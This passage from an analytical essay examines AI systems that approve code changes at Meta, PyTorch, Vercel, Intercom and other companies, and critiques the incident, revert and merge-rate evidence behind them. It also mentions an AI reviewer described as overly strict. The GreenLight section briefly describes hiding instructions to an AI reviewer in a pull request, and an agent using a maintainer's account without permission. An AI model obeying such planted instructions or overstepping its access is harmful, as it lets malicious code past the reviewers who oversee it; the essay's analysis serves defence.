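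Meta also relaxed a limit on the risk score, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this increased the number of approvals without making the code less safe, but their results don't establish either point. They report an approval rate of 60.31% after the relaxation but none from before it. The revert and incident rates they cite cover all 535,000 changes, including those made before the relaxation.

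A rough calculation shows that the incident rate could have doubled under the new limit without changing such a total. The incident rate for changes RADAR reviewed was a fiftieth of the rate for other changes. If other changes still caused incidents at the 2023 rate, the reviewed changes would have caused about 18 in all. Four of these might have come from 200,000 changes under the old limit and 14 from the 335,000 under the new one, which is about twice the rate.

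### How much selection could explain

Changes that RADAR reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes. Adams and colleagues used a statistical test to rule out chance as the explanation for this and for the fiftyfold difference in incidents. The test can't show whether RADAR prevented harm or received changes that were unlikely to cause any.

As an example of what the Diff Risk Score can do, Adams and colleagues describe flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose Meta makes 100,000 changes and 100 of them would cause an incident. The score flags 10,000 changes, which include 60 of the 100. The other 90,000 include the remaining 40. The unflagged changes therefore have 0.44 times the average incident rate:

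(1 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.44

The flagged changes have 6 times the average incident rate (0.6 / 0.1). If Meta merged every unflagged change without review, the unflagged changes would have less than a thirteenth of the flagged changes' incident rate, even though nobody had found or fixed any bugs.

The same calculation works for the models that Abreu and colleagues tested:

| Risk model | Changes flagged | Incident-causing changes caught | Incident rate of the unflagged changes (average = 1) | Incident rate of the flagged changes (average = 1) |
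|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older statistical model | 10% | 27.9% | 0.80 | 2.8 |
| Best language model | 10% | 42.3% | 0.64 | 4.2 |
| Example given for the current score | 10% | 60% | 0.44 | 6.0 |
| Older statistical model | 50% | 84.6% | 0.31 | 1.7 |
| Best language model | 50% | 88.5% | 0.23 | 1.8 |

The half of changes that the best language model ranked safest had 0.23 times the average incident rate. If RADAR had merged only a small sample of that half, the merged changes would have had about a quarter of the incident rate of all other changes. If it had merged the whole half, they would have had about an eighth. Selection by risk score could therefore explain a fourfold to eightfold difference in incident rate.

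RADAR's other rules could explain much of what remains. They exclude sensitive code and runbooks with recent incidents, and the AI reviewer favors changes such as formatting and documentation. Abreu and colleagues note that a change that only adds comments can never cause an incident. If nine in ten approved changes were of that kind and the tenth was as risky as the average change in the safest half, the overall incident rate would be 0.023 times the average, close to a fiftieth. Adams and colleagues don't report how many approved changes were of each kind, so this is only a possible explanation.

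The difference between the two safety figures also suggests selection. RADAR's changes were reverted a third as often as other changes but caused incidents only a fiftieth as often, so they caused far fewer incidents per revert. One would expect this if they mostly affected code where a mistake does little harm. Meta also trained the risk score to predict incidents, not reverts.

Another problem is that the rates are calculated from all the changes RADAR reviewed, not just those it merged. About 204,000 of the reviewed changes didn't merge through RADAR. Some presumably merged after a human review, but any that never merged couldn't cause an incident and still lowered the rate. If none of the 204,000 merged, and the figures for other changes count only merged ones, RADAR's incident rate would be about 1/31 of the rate for other changes, and its revert rate would be a little over half.

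Adams and colleagues acknowledge much of this uncertainty. Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, and the mix of eligible changes may have shifted as the system expanded. Engineers can fix a fault before it counts as an incident, and they sometimes revert a change only as a precaution. It can be hard to tell which change caused an incident when several merge close together.

Selection is a serious problem for the claim that RADAR reviews code as well as people do, but it matters less for Meta's decision about whether human review is worth the time it takes. If RADAR has identified a large group of changes that almost never cause incidents, reading them all would be a poor use of engineers' time, regardless of why they are safe.

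Adams and colleagues report that experts at Meta examined the incidents and judged that none were "to have been detected by a human reviewer", which presumably means that a reviewer would not have caught the fault. This is somewhat reassuring, because hindsight usually makes a bug look easier to spot. But Adams and colleagues don't describe how the experts decided.

A better test would be to send a random sample of approved changes to human reviewers before merging and count the serious flaws they found. Comparing incident rates with and without human review would be much slower. If RADAR's changes cause about 18 incidents per 535,000 changes, Meta would need roughly 1.4 million changes in each group to reliably detect that human review had halved the rate.

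### A reduction of "over 330%"

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%" compared with human-reviewed changes. Time to close runs from when the author publishes a change until it merges or the author abandons it. It can't fall by more than 100%, because a 100% reduction would bring it to zero. The table of results repeats the figure without giving either median in hours.

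The authors probably divided the difference by the shorter time instead of the longer one. For example, if a typical RADAR change closes in 10 hours and a human-reviewed one in 43, the human-reviewed change takes 330% longer, and the reduction is 77%. If they meant that human-reviewed changes take 3.3 times as long, the reduction is 70%, which is still large.

They also report that the median time spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation that RADAR saves time by removing the wait for a reviewer. If the RADAR change closes in 10 hours, its review takes at most 10 hours, so a 35% reduction means that the human review took at most 15.4 hours. Faster review therefore saved at most 5.4 of the 33 hours. Unless the two figures cover different sets of changes, most of the saving must have come from something else, perhaps from simple changes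 needing fewer revisions.

The study describes its method as being in the style of difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time. Suppose the average time to close fell from 40 hours to 10 for the kinds of change that RADAR now handles, and from 50 to 43 for other changes. The first group improved by 30 hours, but the second improved by 7 without RADAR, so the estimated effect is 23 hours. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without RADAR.

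Adams and colleagues say that they don't provide the full model. They compare RADAR's changes with human-reviewed ones but give no times from before RADAR, so the published figures contain only the difference between the two groups. Changes simple enough for RADAR may always have closed faster. Moving them out of the human queue also leaves reviewers with harder changes, which could raise the median time for human review and make RADAR look even faster.

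### GreenLight and trust in the author

PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library that began at Meta, now has its own version of RADAR, called GreenLight. PyTorch (2026) announced the plan in a May playbook for AI coding. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that GreenLight now lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the project's maintainers, the people responsible for its code.

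The plan was to limit automatic approval to changes by maintainers who already have the right to approve changes to the same files. According to PyTorch, RADAR is "predicated on trust of the author". At Meta, the human authors are employees, and RADAR doesn't approve changes to open-source code. But anyone can send a pull request to PyTorch, so an attacker could disguise a harmful change as a routine clean-up, hide instructions to the AI reviewer in it, and keep trying until one version got through.

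A maintainer who can approve other people's changes to a file could already let harmful code into it, so automatic approval under this limit doesn't give that power to anyone new. But it lets one person do what used to take two. If an attacker took over a maintainer's account, or an agent used it without permission, the AI reviewer might be the only check left before the code merged.

PyTorch's rules about reading code also make GreenLight different from RADAR's handling of RACER. In May, the project did not accept unreviewed AI-generated code in its main repository, and it expected people who had agents write their code to read every line themselves. If maintainers follow that rule, GreenLight removes the second human reader, but the person who used the agent has still read the change. When RADAR merges a change from RACER, there may be no human reader at all. PyTorch experiments with unread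 code only in separate repositories, where a named person is still accountable for it.

PyTorch said it intended only to remove delays for pull requests that were already easy to review, not to lower its standard for merging. As evidence, it cited the Meta team's own experience that RADAR's approvals "are good". The project doesn't appear to have published approval, revert or incident rates for GreenLight, so we can't yet tell whether it has kept to that standard.

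One PyTorch developer has described the opposite problem, an AI reviewer that was too strict. In October, Yang (2026) complained in *AI Agents* that Claude was "overly aggressive" and wrote guidance for it on when a problem should hold up a change. One of his rules is that problems already in the code should be fixed separately. He doesn't say whether Claude was working as part of GreenLight. An overly strict reviewer mainly wastes maintainers' time, but relaxing it could let more bad changes through, and Yang gives no error rates from before or after his guidance.

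## Company trials of AI approval, and what merge and revert rates show

Meta compared the changes RADAR handled with all other changes at the company, so RADAR's selection of safe changes could explain much of the difference. The web-hosting company Vercel made a closer comparison, looking only at changes an AI model had rated low-risk and comparing those merged without review with those a person had reviewed.

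Vercel ran the trial in the repository, or shared codebase, that holds its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and customer dashboards. According to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, this repository gets more than 400 pull requests a week, and every one used to need a person's approval. The average pull request took 29 hours to merge once it was ready for review. More than half of the approvals came without a comment, and 18% took less than five minutes. Vercel concluded that most reviews weren't catching anything.

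### How Vercel's trial worked

Google's Gemini model reads the title, description and edited lines of each pull request and labels it high or low risk. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure are high-risk. Styling, tests, documentation, restructured code and switched-off features are low-risk. The model must quote lines from the change before labelling it, and it chooses "low" if it finds no evidence of risk. Fixed rules override the model by labelling any change to 100 or more files high-risk and requiring a human reviewer for changes to certain protected files.

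The classifier rates 92% of security changes as high-risk, compared with 0.2% of styling changes. The other 8% of security changes can merge without human review unless they touch a protected file. Vercel writes that an attacker who fooled the classifier could at worst get one low-risk pull request approved. That seems too optimistic, because an attacker would try to get a dangerous change labelled low-risk. The protected files and a rule that first-time contributors never get automatic approval are better defences, because neither depends on the model's judgement.

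Vercel introduced the system in three phases. At first, the classifier only labelled pull requests, while the team spent about three weeks adjusting its instructions. Next, it posted its reasons on every pull request, and engineers could report mistakes. Finally, it began approving low-risk changes, but authors could still ask for a human review.

Before the trial, Vercel also decided to end it if the revert rate rose above 5.1% (three times the usual 1.7%), if there were more than 7.2 rollbacks a week, or if the team turned against the idea. Setting limits in advance makes it harder to explain away bad results later. But the revert limit was very loose for low-risk changes, since the usual 1.7% included risky ones. If Vercel applied it to the unreviewed changes, engineers could have reverted 34 of the 671 without ending the trial.

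### Zero reverts in 671 changes

Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that merged without review and two (0.39%) of the 513 that a person had reviewed. Vercel says that skipping review "made no measurable difference".

The true revert rate for unreviewed changes could still be above zero. Call it p, and let n be the number of changes. The rate observed in a sample usually falls within 1.96 standard errors of p, where one standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The upper end of the 95% interval is the value of p for which an observed rate of zero is exactly 1.96 standard errors too low:

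p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives

p = 1.96² / (n + 1.96²) = 3.84 / 674.84 = 0.57%

Vercel rounds this to 0.6%. The same method, known as the Wilson interval, gives the reviewed changes a range of 0.1% to 1.4%.

The results don't show a clear difference between the two groups. Even if review had no effect on reverts, there would be a 19% chance of both reverts falling in the reviewed group (513/1,184 × 512/1,183).

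The results also don't show that the two groups have equal revert rates. The approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.25 percentage points higher without review to 1.4 points lower. For example, skipping review could have doubled the rate from 0.2% to 0.4% and still produced these results. Vercel would need about 6,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.39%. Collecting them would take about seven months at 400 pull requests a week, even if every one were low-risk.

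Authors chose whether to ask for a review, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix. They probably asked more often when a change worried them, which would raise the reviewed group's revert rate. But reviewers may have lowered that rate by catching bugs before the merge. Since 70% of the voluntary reviews contained no comments, the trial mostly compared unreviewed changes with lightly reviewed ones.

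Reviewers formally requested changes on 0.9% of low-risk pull requests. At the same rate, they would have requested changes on about six of the 671 that merged without review. The problems in those six may have been trivial, or nobody may have noticed them yet.

The 58% in the title is also hard to match to the counts. The 671 unreviewed changes were 57% of the low-risk ones, so they must have been a smaller share of all pull requests. The 58% may come from a different period or refer only to low-risk changes.

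### The rollback that a person approved

Rollbacks fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week during the trial, and Vercel traced none of them to an automatically approved change. Only one rollback involved an incident, which came from a change to the code that redirects visitors to another page. The classifier had rated that change high-risk, and a person had reviewed, approved and merged it.

Vercel writes that the classifier "caught the dangerous change, but the human let it through". The label meant only that the change touched something sensitive, but didn't identify the fault. The case shows that human review doesn't guarantee that a change is safe, but it provides little evidence about whether low-risk changes need a reviewer.

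How reviewers used the time they saved is a better argument for the policy. Their load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and large high-risk changes got a first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. The share of high-risk changes on which reviewers raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. The extra time may not explain that rise, because Vercel had also begun posting warnings on those changes. The share of high-risk changes that reviewers approved with barely a look was 11.9%, little changed from 12.4% before.

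### Intercom's tenfold gap

*AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer-service software company Intercom, reports that over 93% of pull requests in the company's two main codebases are agent-driven and that over 19% merge with no human reviewer. On a discussion page run by Fin, Intercom's AI product, chief technology officer Darragh Curran explains that "agent-driven" means an engineer describes the problem and Claude Code writes all the code.

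Intercom's review agent divides each review among several smaller agents. One checks whether the change matches its stated purpose, and another looks for errors in logic. In a test on old pull requests, the agent objected to a one-line change to the wording of a page. The engineers assumed the objection was wrong until they found that the new wording contradicted a rule elsewhere in the code. The agent does not approve large changes and asks authors to split them.

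Intercom gives these revert rates:

| Code | Written by AI | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Backend (runs on Intercom's servers) | 0.53% | 5.39% |
| Frontend (runs in the customer's browser) | 0.22% | 2.00% |

The table compares pull requests by who wrote them, not who approved them, so the gap isn't direct evidence for Intercom's approval system, although Intercom presents it that way. If agents write 93% of pull requests and only 19% merge without a human reviewer, people must have approved most of the agents' code. The evidence on automatic approval comes from a pilot of just over 100 pull requests. None were reverted, but that result is compatible with a true revert rate as high as 3.7%. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, AI both wrote and approved another 497 merged pull requests, but Intercom doesn't say how many it later reverted.

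Differences in the tasks could produce the whole backend gap. Suppose engineers revert 0.3% of easy changes and 8% of difficult ones, whoever wrote them. If 3% of the agents' changes are difficult, their revert rate is

0.97 × 0.3% + 0.03 × 8% = 0.53%

If 66% of the changes people write by hand are difficult, their rate is

0.34 × 0.3% + 0.66 × 8% = 5.4%

This would match Intercom's figures even if the agents were no better than the engineers at either kind of task. The work would have to be divided very unevenly, but people now write only about 7% of the pull requests and probably keep many of the awkward ones. Intercom doesn't report the mix of tasks or adjust for it.

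Intercom also doesn't define "revert rate", and that definition might matter even more. A revert is itself a pull request, and an engineer can often create one by clicking a button. If Intercom counted the share of each group's pull requests that *were* reverts, a person who reverted an agent's mistake would raise the revert rate for people. For example, agents might open 930 of 1,000 pull requests and people the other 70. If four of those 70 were reverts, people would have a revert rate of 5.7%, even if agents had written all four of the faulty changes.

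Intercom also reports that downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while the number of releases doubled. Customers care more about downtime than about revert rates, but the company was also changing many other things, so the automatic reviewer may have contributed little to the improvement.

### Customer.io and GitHub Copilot

Customer.io, whose software businesses use to message their customers, reports no production incidents after 500 AI-approved pull requests. Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* describes how the system first rates a change's complexity, then raises the rating if the change touches a risky area such as permissions. It considers reassuring evidence, such as tests or a plan for undoing the change, only after those two steps, so that good tests can't make a large redesign count as simple.

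Zero incidents in 500 changes is weak evidence that the changes were safer than usual, because incidents are rare anyway. If the changes had been as risky as the average change in Meta's 2023 data, where one in 594 caused an incident, there would still have been a 43% chance of seeing none.

The AI approves over 60% of Customer.io's pull requests. Those merge in a median of 33 minutes, compared with 3.5 hours for all pull requests before the system existed. Part of the improvement arises because the AI-approved changes are easy, while the 3.5-hour figure also included difficult ones. Bates says high-risk changes now take about a day to approve.

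Other companies can now do something similar without building their own system. On 1 September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that its AI reviewer's approval can count towards the approvals a repository requires before a merge. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and new edits to the pull request cancel the approval.

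Five days earlier, GitHub (2026) had announced that Copilot could automatically review pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent. GitHub doesn't say in either notice whether Copilot can also approve that agent's work. If it can, a repository that requires one approval could merge a change without a person looking at it. GitHub gives no figures in its notice about approvals on how often Copilot approves a bad change, so a team that turns the feature on will have to measure that itself.

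### What a merge rate measures

The share of an agent's pull requests that get merged depends on whether anyone reviews the work and who can merge it, as well as on how good the agent is. Developers often use this share to judge agents.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes, compares pull requests by people and agents in five repositories. People's pull requests were merged 80% of the time and agents' 41%. Among pull requests that someone other than the author had approved, the rates were almost the same, at 96% for people and 95% for agents. Most of the overall gap came from people who merged their own work without approval.

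In one of these repositories, airbyte, people submitted 162 pull requests. Another person approved only 17 of them, yet 152 were merged. Agents submitted 169, of which 72 were approved and 71 were merged. The agents' pull requests were approved about four times as often as the people's but merged less than half as often. People had a high merge rate because they could merge their own changes without approval, and an agent with the same permission could also have a very high merge rate.

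Merge rates also depend on the project. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) looks at code that sets up servers and networks. Pull requests whose authors used an agent without disclosing it merged 8.5 percentage points more often than human ones overall, but 4 points less often within the same repository. The agents had done more of their work in projects that merge most of the pull requests they receive.

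Agents' pull requests are often merged with little sign of human involvement. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged pull requests from agents and found no feedback exchange or reviewer edits in 79% of them. Of GitHub Copilot's 49 merged pull requests, 29 showed human involvement, compared with only one of OpenAI Codex's 167. Some reviewers may have read the code and had no comments, so these figures don't prove that the code was merged unread.

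Counts of recorded reviews can also mislead if they include reviews by AI. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71% of agents' pull requests in the repositories it studied received a review, but 58% of those were reviewed only by AI. Only about 30% of all the agents' pull requests therefore had a recorded review by a person.

Review by AI alone doesn't always raise the merge rate. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged 45% of the time when only AI had reviewed them and 68% when only people had. Authors or maintainers had abandoned many of the rest, perhaps for lack of interest. A merge rate can therefore be low because of neglect or high because of too little scrutiny.

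### A falling share of human review

Amplifying's *Autonomy* index samples merged pull requests from agents on public GitHub. Its main figure covers only repositories that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars (users' bookmarks), to leave out most personal experiments. People reviewed 55.7% of 230 such pull requests in the sample from 7 May to 5 June 2026, and 45.5% of 268 in the sample from 16 July to 14 August.

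| Agent | Human-reviewed, May–June | Human-reviewed, July–August |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 87.5% | 70.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 78.3% | 79.5% |
| Devin | 41.7% | 32% |
| OpenAI Codex | 38.7% | 32% |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| ZCode | Not in the sample | 13.3% |

The overall share fell by about 10 percentage points (95% interval roughly 1 to 19). The interval would be wider if it accounted for projects that contributed several pull requests, since one project's habits can affect all of its pull requests.

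Some of the fall may also come from adding ZCode, whose work people rarely reviewed. If 45 of the 268 pull requests were ZCode's, the share for the other agents would be about 52%, and the fall would be nearly two-thirds smaller. Claude Code's share rose. So the samples are better evidence that about half of this work merges without a recorded human review than that the share is falling quickly.

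### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, tracks one company as people there reviewed less. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The number of pull requests opened per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

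Some of that increase may have had causes other than AI. Using a difference-in-differences comparison with coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to adopting AI and continuing to use it. The rest of the increase occurred for everyone at about the same time, so they couldn't separate the effect of AI from other causes.

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

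Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before, which is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. LeadDev reports similar evidence from a University of Chicago study of Cursor's agent, in which companies using the agent by default merged 39% more pull requests with no worse revert rates.

But He and colleagues counted pull requests that were themselves reverts, not changes that engineers later reverted. Within the company, pull requests labelled as AI-written were about 6 percentage points less likely to be reverts than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. One would expect this difference if engineers make reverts by hand, and it is about as large as the backend gap Intercom reports.

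The two accounts may resemble each other because they concern the same company. He and colleagues don't name the company, but they describe a maker of customer-support software whose technology chief set a goal of doubling productivity in twelve months, and Intercom describes itself the same way. If the company is the same, the two accounts shouldn't count as separate evidence that AI-written code is safe.

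Engineers can also repair a bad change without reverting it. At the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer had increased 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests and 1.4 times for reverts. The additional fixes may have addressed old problems or repaired new AI-written code. The researchers checked for the second explanation and found that developers were no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with fixes than with new features. They call this test suggestive because they couldn't see whether the fixes touched the same files.

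### More code, but few more releases

A higher number of merged changes is useful only if it leads to software that people want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. They estimated the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone:

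| Measure | Increase after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests | About 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Lines of code increased more than any of these, to 17.3 times the earlier level. With 30% more releases, that implies about 13 times as much code per release. Some of the extra code may have improved the releases, but the study has no direct measure of software quality.

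Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model, in which each stage needs both human work and the output of the previous stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between these two inputs. Any value below 1 means that more of one input is a poor substitute for the other, so writing code faster helps only up to a point, as in Amdahl's formula.

They also found that the number of new apps across four large marketplaces for apps and other software had risen overall since mid-2025, but the apps' total use in the first three months after launch had not. A larger share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Either many of the added apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet, and the data don't show which.

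The figures also show why removing human review might not speed up delivery as much as companies hope. Review is only one of the bottlenecks in the model, and a team that removes it still has to decide which changes are worth releasing and find people who want them.

### Whether a maintainer would merge the work

Passing tests is a poor guide to whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. The AI evaluation group METR showed maintainers pull requests by coding agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that the maintainers would have refused about half. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not revise their work after feedback.

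Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, turned this kind of judgement into a repeatable test with its FrontierCode benchmark. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects spent over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers wrote two kinds of grading criteria. Blockers are criteria a solution must meet before they would merge it, and a solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Other criteria, such as readable code, only affect the score of solutions that pass every blocker.

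Some of the checks address weaknesses in agents' own tests. One runs the agent's new tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. For example, if a test for the discount-code fix also passes on the old checkout page, it can't be testing the fix. Another check fails a change if it touches files unrelated to the task.

The second version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has larger tasks and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, an agent might fix the discount code on the website but leave the same bug in the shop's phone app. A good engineer would look for the bug elsewhere even if the instructions didn't mention the app.

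When the second version came out in October, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for the newer Fable 5.2. A solution that passes every blocker can still lose points for style, so the share that passes must be at least as high as the score, and these scores don't mean that maintainers would refuse more than half of the solutions.

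The tasks are also much harder than the styling and documentation changes that Vercel merges unread, so a model that does badly on FrontierCode could still be safe to use for those changes. The results are more relevant to software factories, where agents work on large changes from incomplete instructions. Cognition sells coding agents, but its own SWE-2 model scored only 23.9% on the benchmark.

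### What reverts miss

Engineers revert a change after someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides that undoing the change is easier than fixing the fault. A policy that reduces how much code people read can therefore lower the revert rate without improving the code. Suppose 1% of changes are flawed, and the team reverts each one whose flaw is noticed. If colleagues who read the code notice half of the flaws, the revert rate is 0.5%. If nobody reads the code and users report only a fifth of the flaws, the rate falls to 0.2%, even though more flaws remain in the software.

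Gradual decline in code quality rarely leads to a revert because no single change breaks anything. In one FrontierCode task, a model had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Lu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the other lines directly. The program's output was correct, but if a developer later changed the function to save warnings to a file, the file would contain only the first line of each long warning. By then, other code might depend on the original change, which would make it hard to revert.

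Security flaws can also go unnoticed for a long time, because the software works normally until someone exploits them. Bates describes a change at Customer.io that passed its tests but would have sent users' names and email addresses to an outside service that stores every request. The company's AI reviewer caught it. Otherwise, customers would have seen nothing wrong, and nobody would have had a reason to revert it. While preparing FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition had an agent audit solutions taken from real projects. The agent found a vulnerability in one project's existing code, which would have counted as a success in a revert rate.

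Unnecessary features can have a revert rate of zero because hardly anyone uses them. Suppose an agent adds a page where customers can rename their old discount codes. The page works perfectly, but only three people ever open it. The team still has to keep it working whenever the checkout changes, and the extra code gives attackers another place to look for vulnerabilities. A count of merged pull requests would include the page, and its revert rate would make it look worthwhile.

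Revert rates also don't measure whether anyone on the team understands the code. A change that works stays merged whether the reviewer read it closely or approved it in ten seconds. The difference becomes apparent later, when the agent can't fix a fault and an engineer has to work out how the code was meant to behave.

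## The argument that human understanding cannot be delegated

An engineer who has to repair something the agents can't fix needs to know how the code works and why it works that way. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, popularised a short version of this worry in 2026: "You can outsource your thinking, but you can't outsource your understanding." Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes it from an interview at AI Ascent, a conference that the investment firm Sequoia held on 20 April (Sequoia, *AI Ascent 2026*, 2026). Ten days later, Karpathy (2026) credited the line to kache, a user of the social network X, who had posted almost the same words on 4 February. AbuAlhaol (2026), in *The Understanding Advantage*, remembers hearing the idea earlier, in 2014, from Tony Bailetti, who directed a technology management programme at Carleton University in Canada.

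Karpathy said in the interview that he was becoming a bottleneck in his own projects, because he still had to know what he was building, why it was worth building and how to direct the agents.

Taken literally, the claim that human understanding cannot be delegated is true almost by definition. Nobody can understand a program on someone else's behalf, just as nobody can learn French for them. It doesn't follow that a team needs anyone to understand its code, and people who run software factories where nobody reads the code think it mostly doesn't. In *You Can Only Outsource The Thinking You've Already Thought*, Skycak instead argues that understanding is the product of thinking, so people can safely hand over only the thinking they have already done.

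### The steps of the argument

The full argument runs as follows:

1. To direct or repair a system, a person needs a mental model of it, an idea of how it works that is good enough to predict what a change will do.
2. People build such models mainly by doing the work or following it closely.
3. Agents take over that work.
4. People therefore lose control of the system over time, even while it works well.

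If directing a system means choosing changes whose effects one can foresee, it requires some kind of mental model by definition. How detailed the model has to be is a question of fact. The owner of the online shop doesn't need to know anything about programming to decide that customers may combine two discount codes. An engineer who has to find out why two codes together sometimes produce a negative price needs to know the order in which the checkout applies them.

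Researchers can test whether people learn a system by working on it, and whether agents remove enough of that work to matter. Testing the conclusion takes longer. If it is right, two teams whose software works equally well today will perform differently in a year, when each has to make a change its agents can't manage. The experiments described below each took place in a single sitting, so they test the first two claims much better than the conclusion.

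### Naur's living and dead programs

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur makes the best-known case for the importance of mental models in software. He argues that the main aim of programming is for programmers to build a theory of how the running program solves the problem at hand, and that producing the program is secondary. Someone who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the real-world task, say why it is the way it is, and see how to fit in a new demand.

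Naur considers a program alive while the team that has its theory controls changes to it. The program dies when that team breaks up, although it may keep running and producing useful results. People notice the death only when someone asks for a change and nobody can give an intelligent answer. A new team can revive the program by rebuilding the theory. By this definition, software that agents wrote and nobody has studied is already dead when it ships, unless an agent can have the theory. Naur didn't consider that possibility.

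His main example is a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into instructions a machine can run. The group that wrote it gave the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice to a second group that had to extend the compiler. Several of the second group's major proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length and relied on patches that would have ruined the design. The first group spotted these problems at once and suggested simple solutions. Years later, after other programmers had changed the compiler further without the first group's help, the original structure was still visible but no longer effective.

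This is one case, told by a participant, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that good documentation is enough. Naur went further and claimed that no documentation could convey the whole theory, because part of the theory is the ability to see that a new demand resembles something the program already does. *Programming as Theory Building* compares this ability to recognising faces, tunes or the taste of wine, which people do without being able to state a rule.

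Computers now recognise faces too, having learned from examples instead of written rules. Even if Naur is right that programmers can't write the theory down, a machine might still be able to acquire it. The FrontierCode benchmark, graded by maintainers, is a rough modern version of his compiler case. Even the best model's results suggest that agents working from the code alone still often miss what the maintainers know.

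### Bainbridge's operators

Two years before Naur's paper, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in automated factories and power plants. In her *Ironies of Automation* (1983), designers consider human operators unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operators are left with whatever the designers couldn't automate, which tends to be the hardest part. They have to watch for faults and take over when the automatic controls fail.

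Taking over requires more skill than running the plant on an ordinary day, but skill fades without practice, which operators of an automated plant get little of. They also need to know what the plant is currently doing, which takes time to work out if they haven't been running it. Bainbridge noted that the operators of her day had learned by controlling plants by hand, an advantage that later generations wouldn't have. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) applies her ironies to programmers, who are moving from producing code to evaluating it. Most of the engineers who supervise agents today also learned by doing the work themselves, so their success is weak evidence that people without that experience could supervise agents well.

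Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they would so rarely have to step in. She did not conclude that companies should automate less.

Software teams have a large advantage over plant operators because they can often roll back a bad release and then study the problem for a week, while an operator may have minutes before a reactor overheats. Rollback is less helpful if the fault has already corrupted the data, or if nobody knows how to make the next change.

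### Comprehension debt

Comprehension debt is a more gradual counterpart to Naur's dead program. Osmani (2026), in *Comprehension Debt*, defines it as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any human genuinely understands. He compares it with technical debt, the future work created by shortcuts in the code. Technical debt shows up as slow builds and tangled code, and a team usually knows roughly where it took the shortcuts. Comprehension debt can build up while the code looks clean and every test passes. It comes from hundreds of reviews in which the code seemed fine and another pull request was waiting.

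Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, uses "cognitive debt" to describe a team's lack of understanding of its software. She writes that no one person has ever understood all of a large system, so what matters is whether the team as a whole understands enough to change it safely. She adds a third kind, intent debt, which is missing information about what the software is for. For example, if wholesale customers may never use discount codes, but nobody wrote that down and the code allows it, neither a new engineer nor an agent can learn the rule from the code.

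Storey's main example is a team of students in her entrepreneurship course. By week eight, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. The example illustrates the problem well but is poor evidence that AI caused it, since student teams in a hurry also got into this state before AI. In *11 posts tagged “cognitive-debt”*, Willison (2026), an experienced programmer, reports the same problem after he tried adding whole features without reviewing the code. The approach worked surprisingly well, but he got lost in his own projects and could no longer decide with confidence what to do next.

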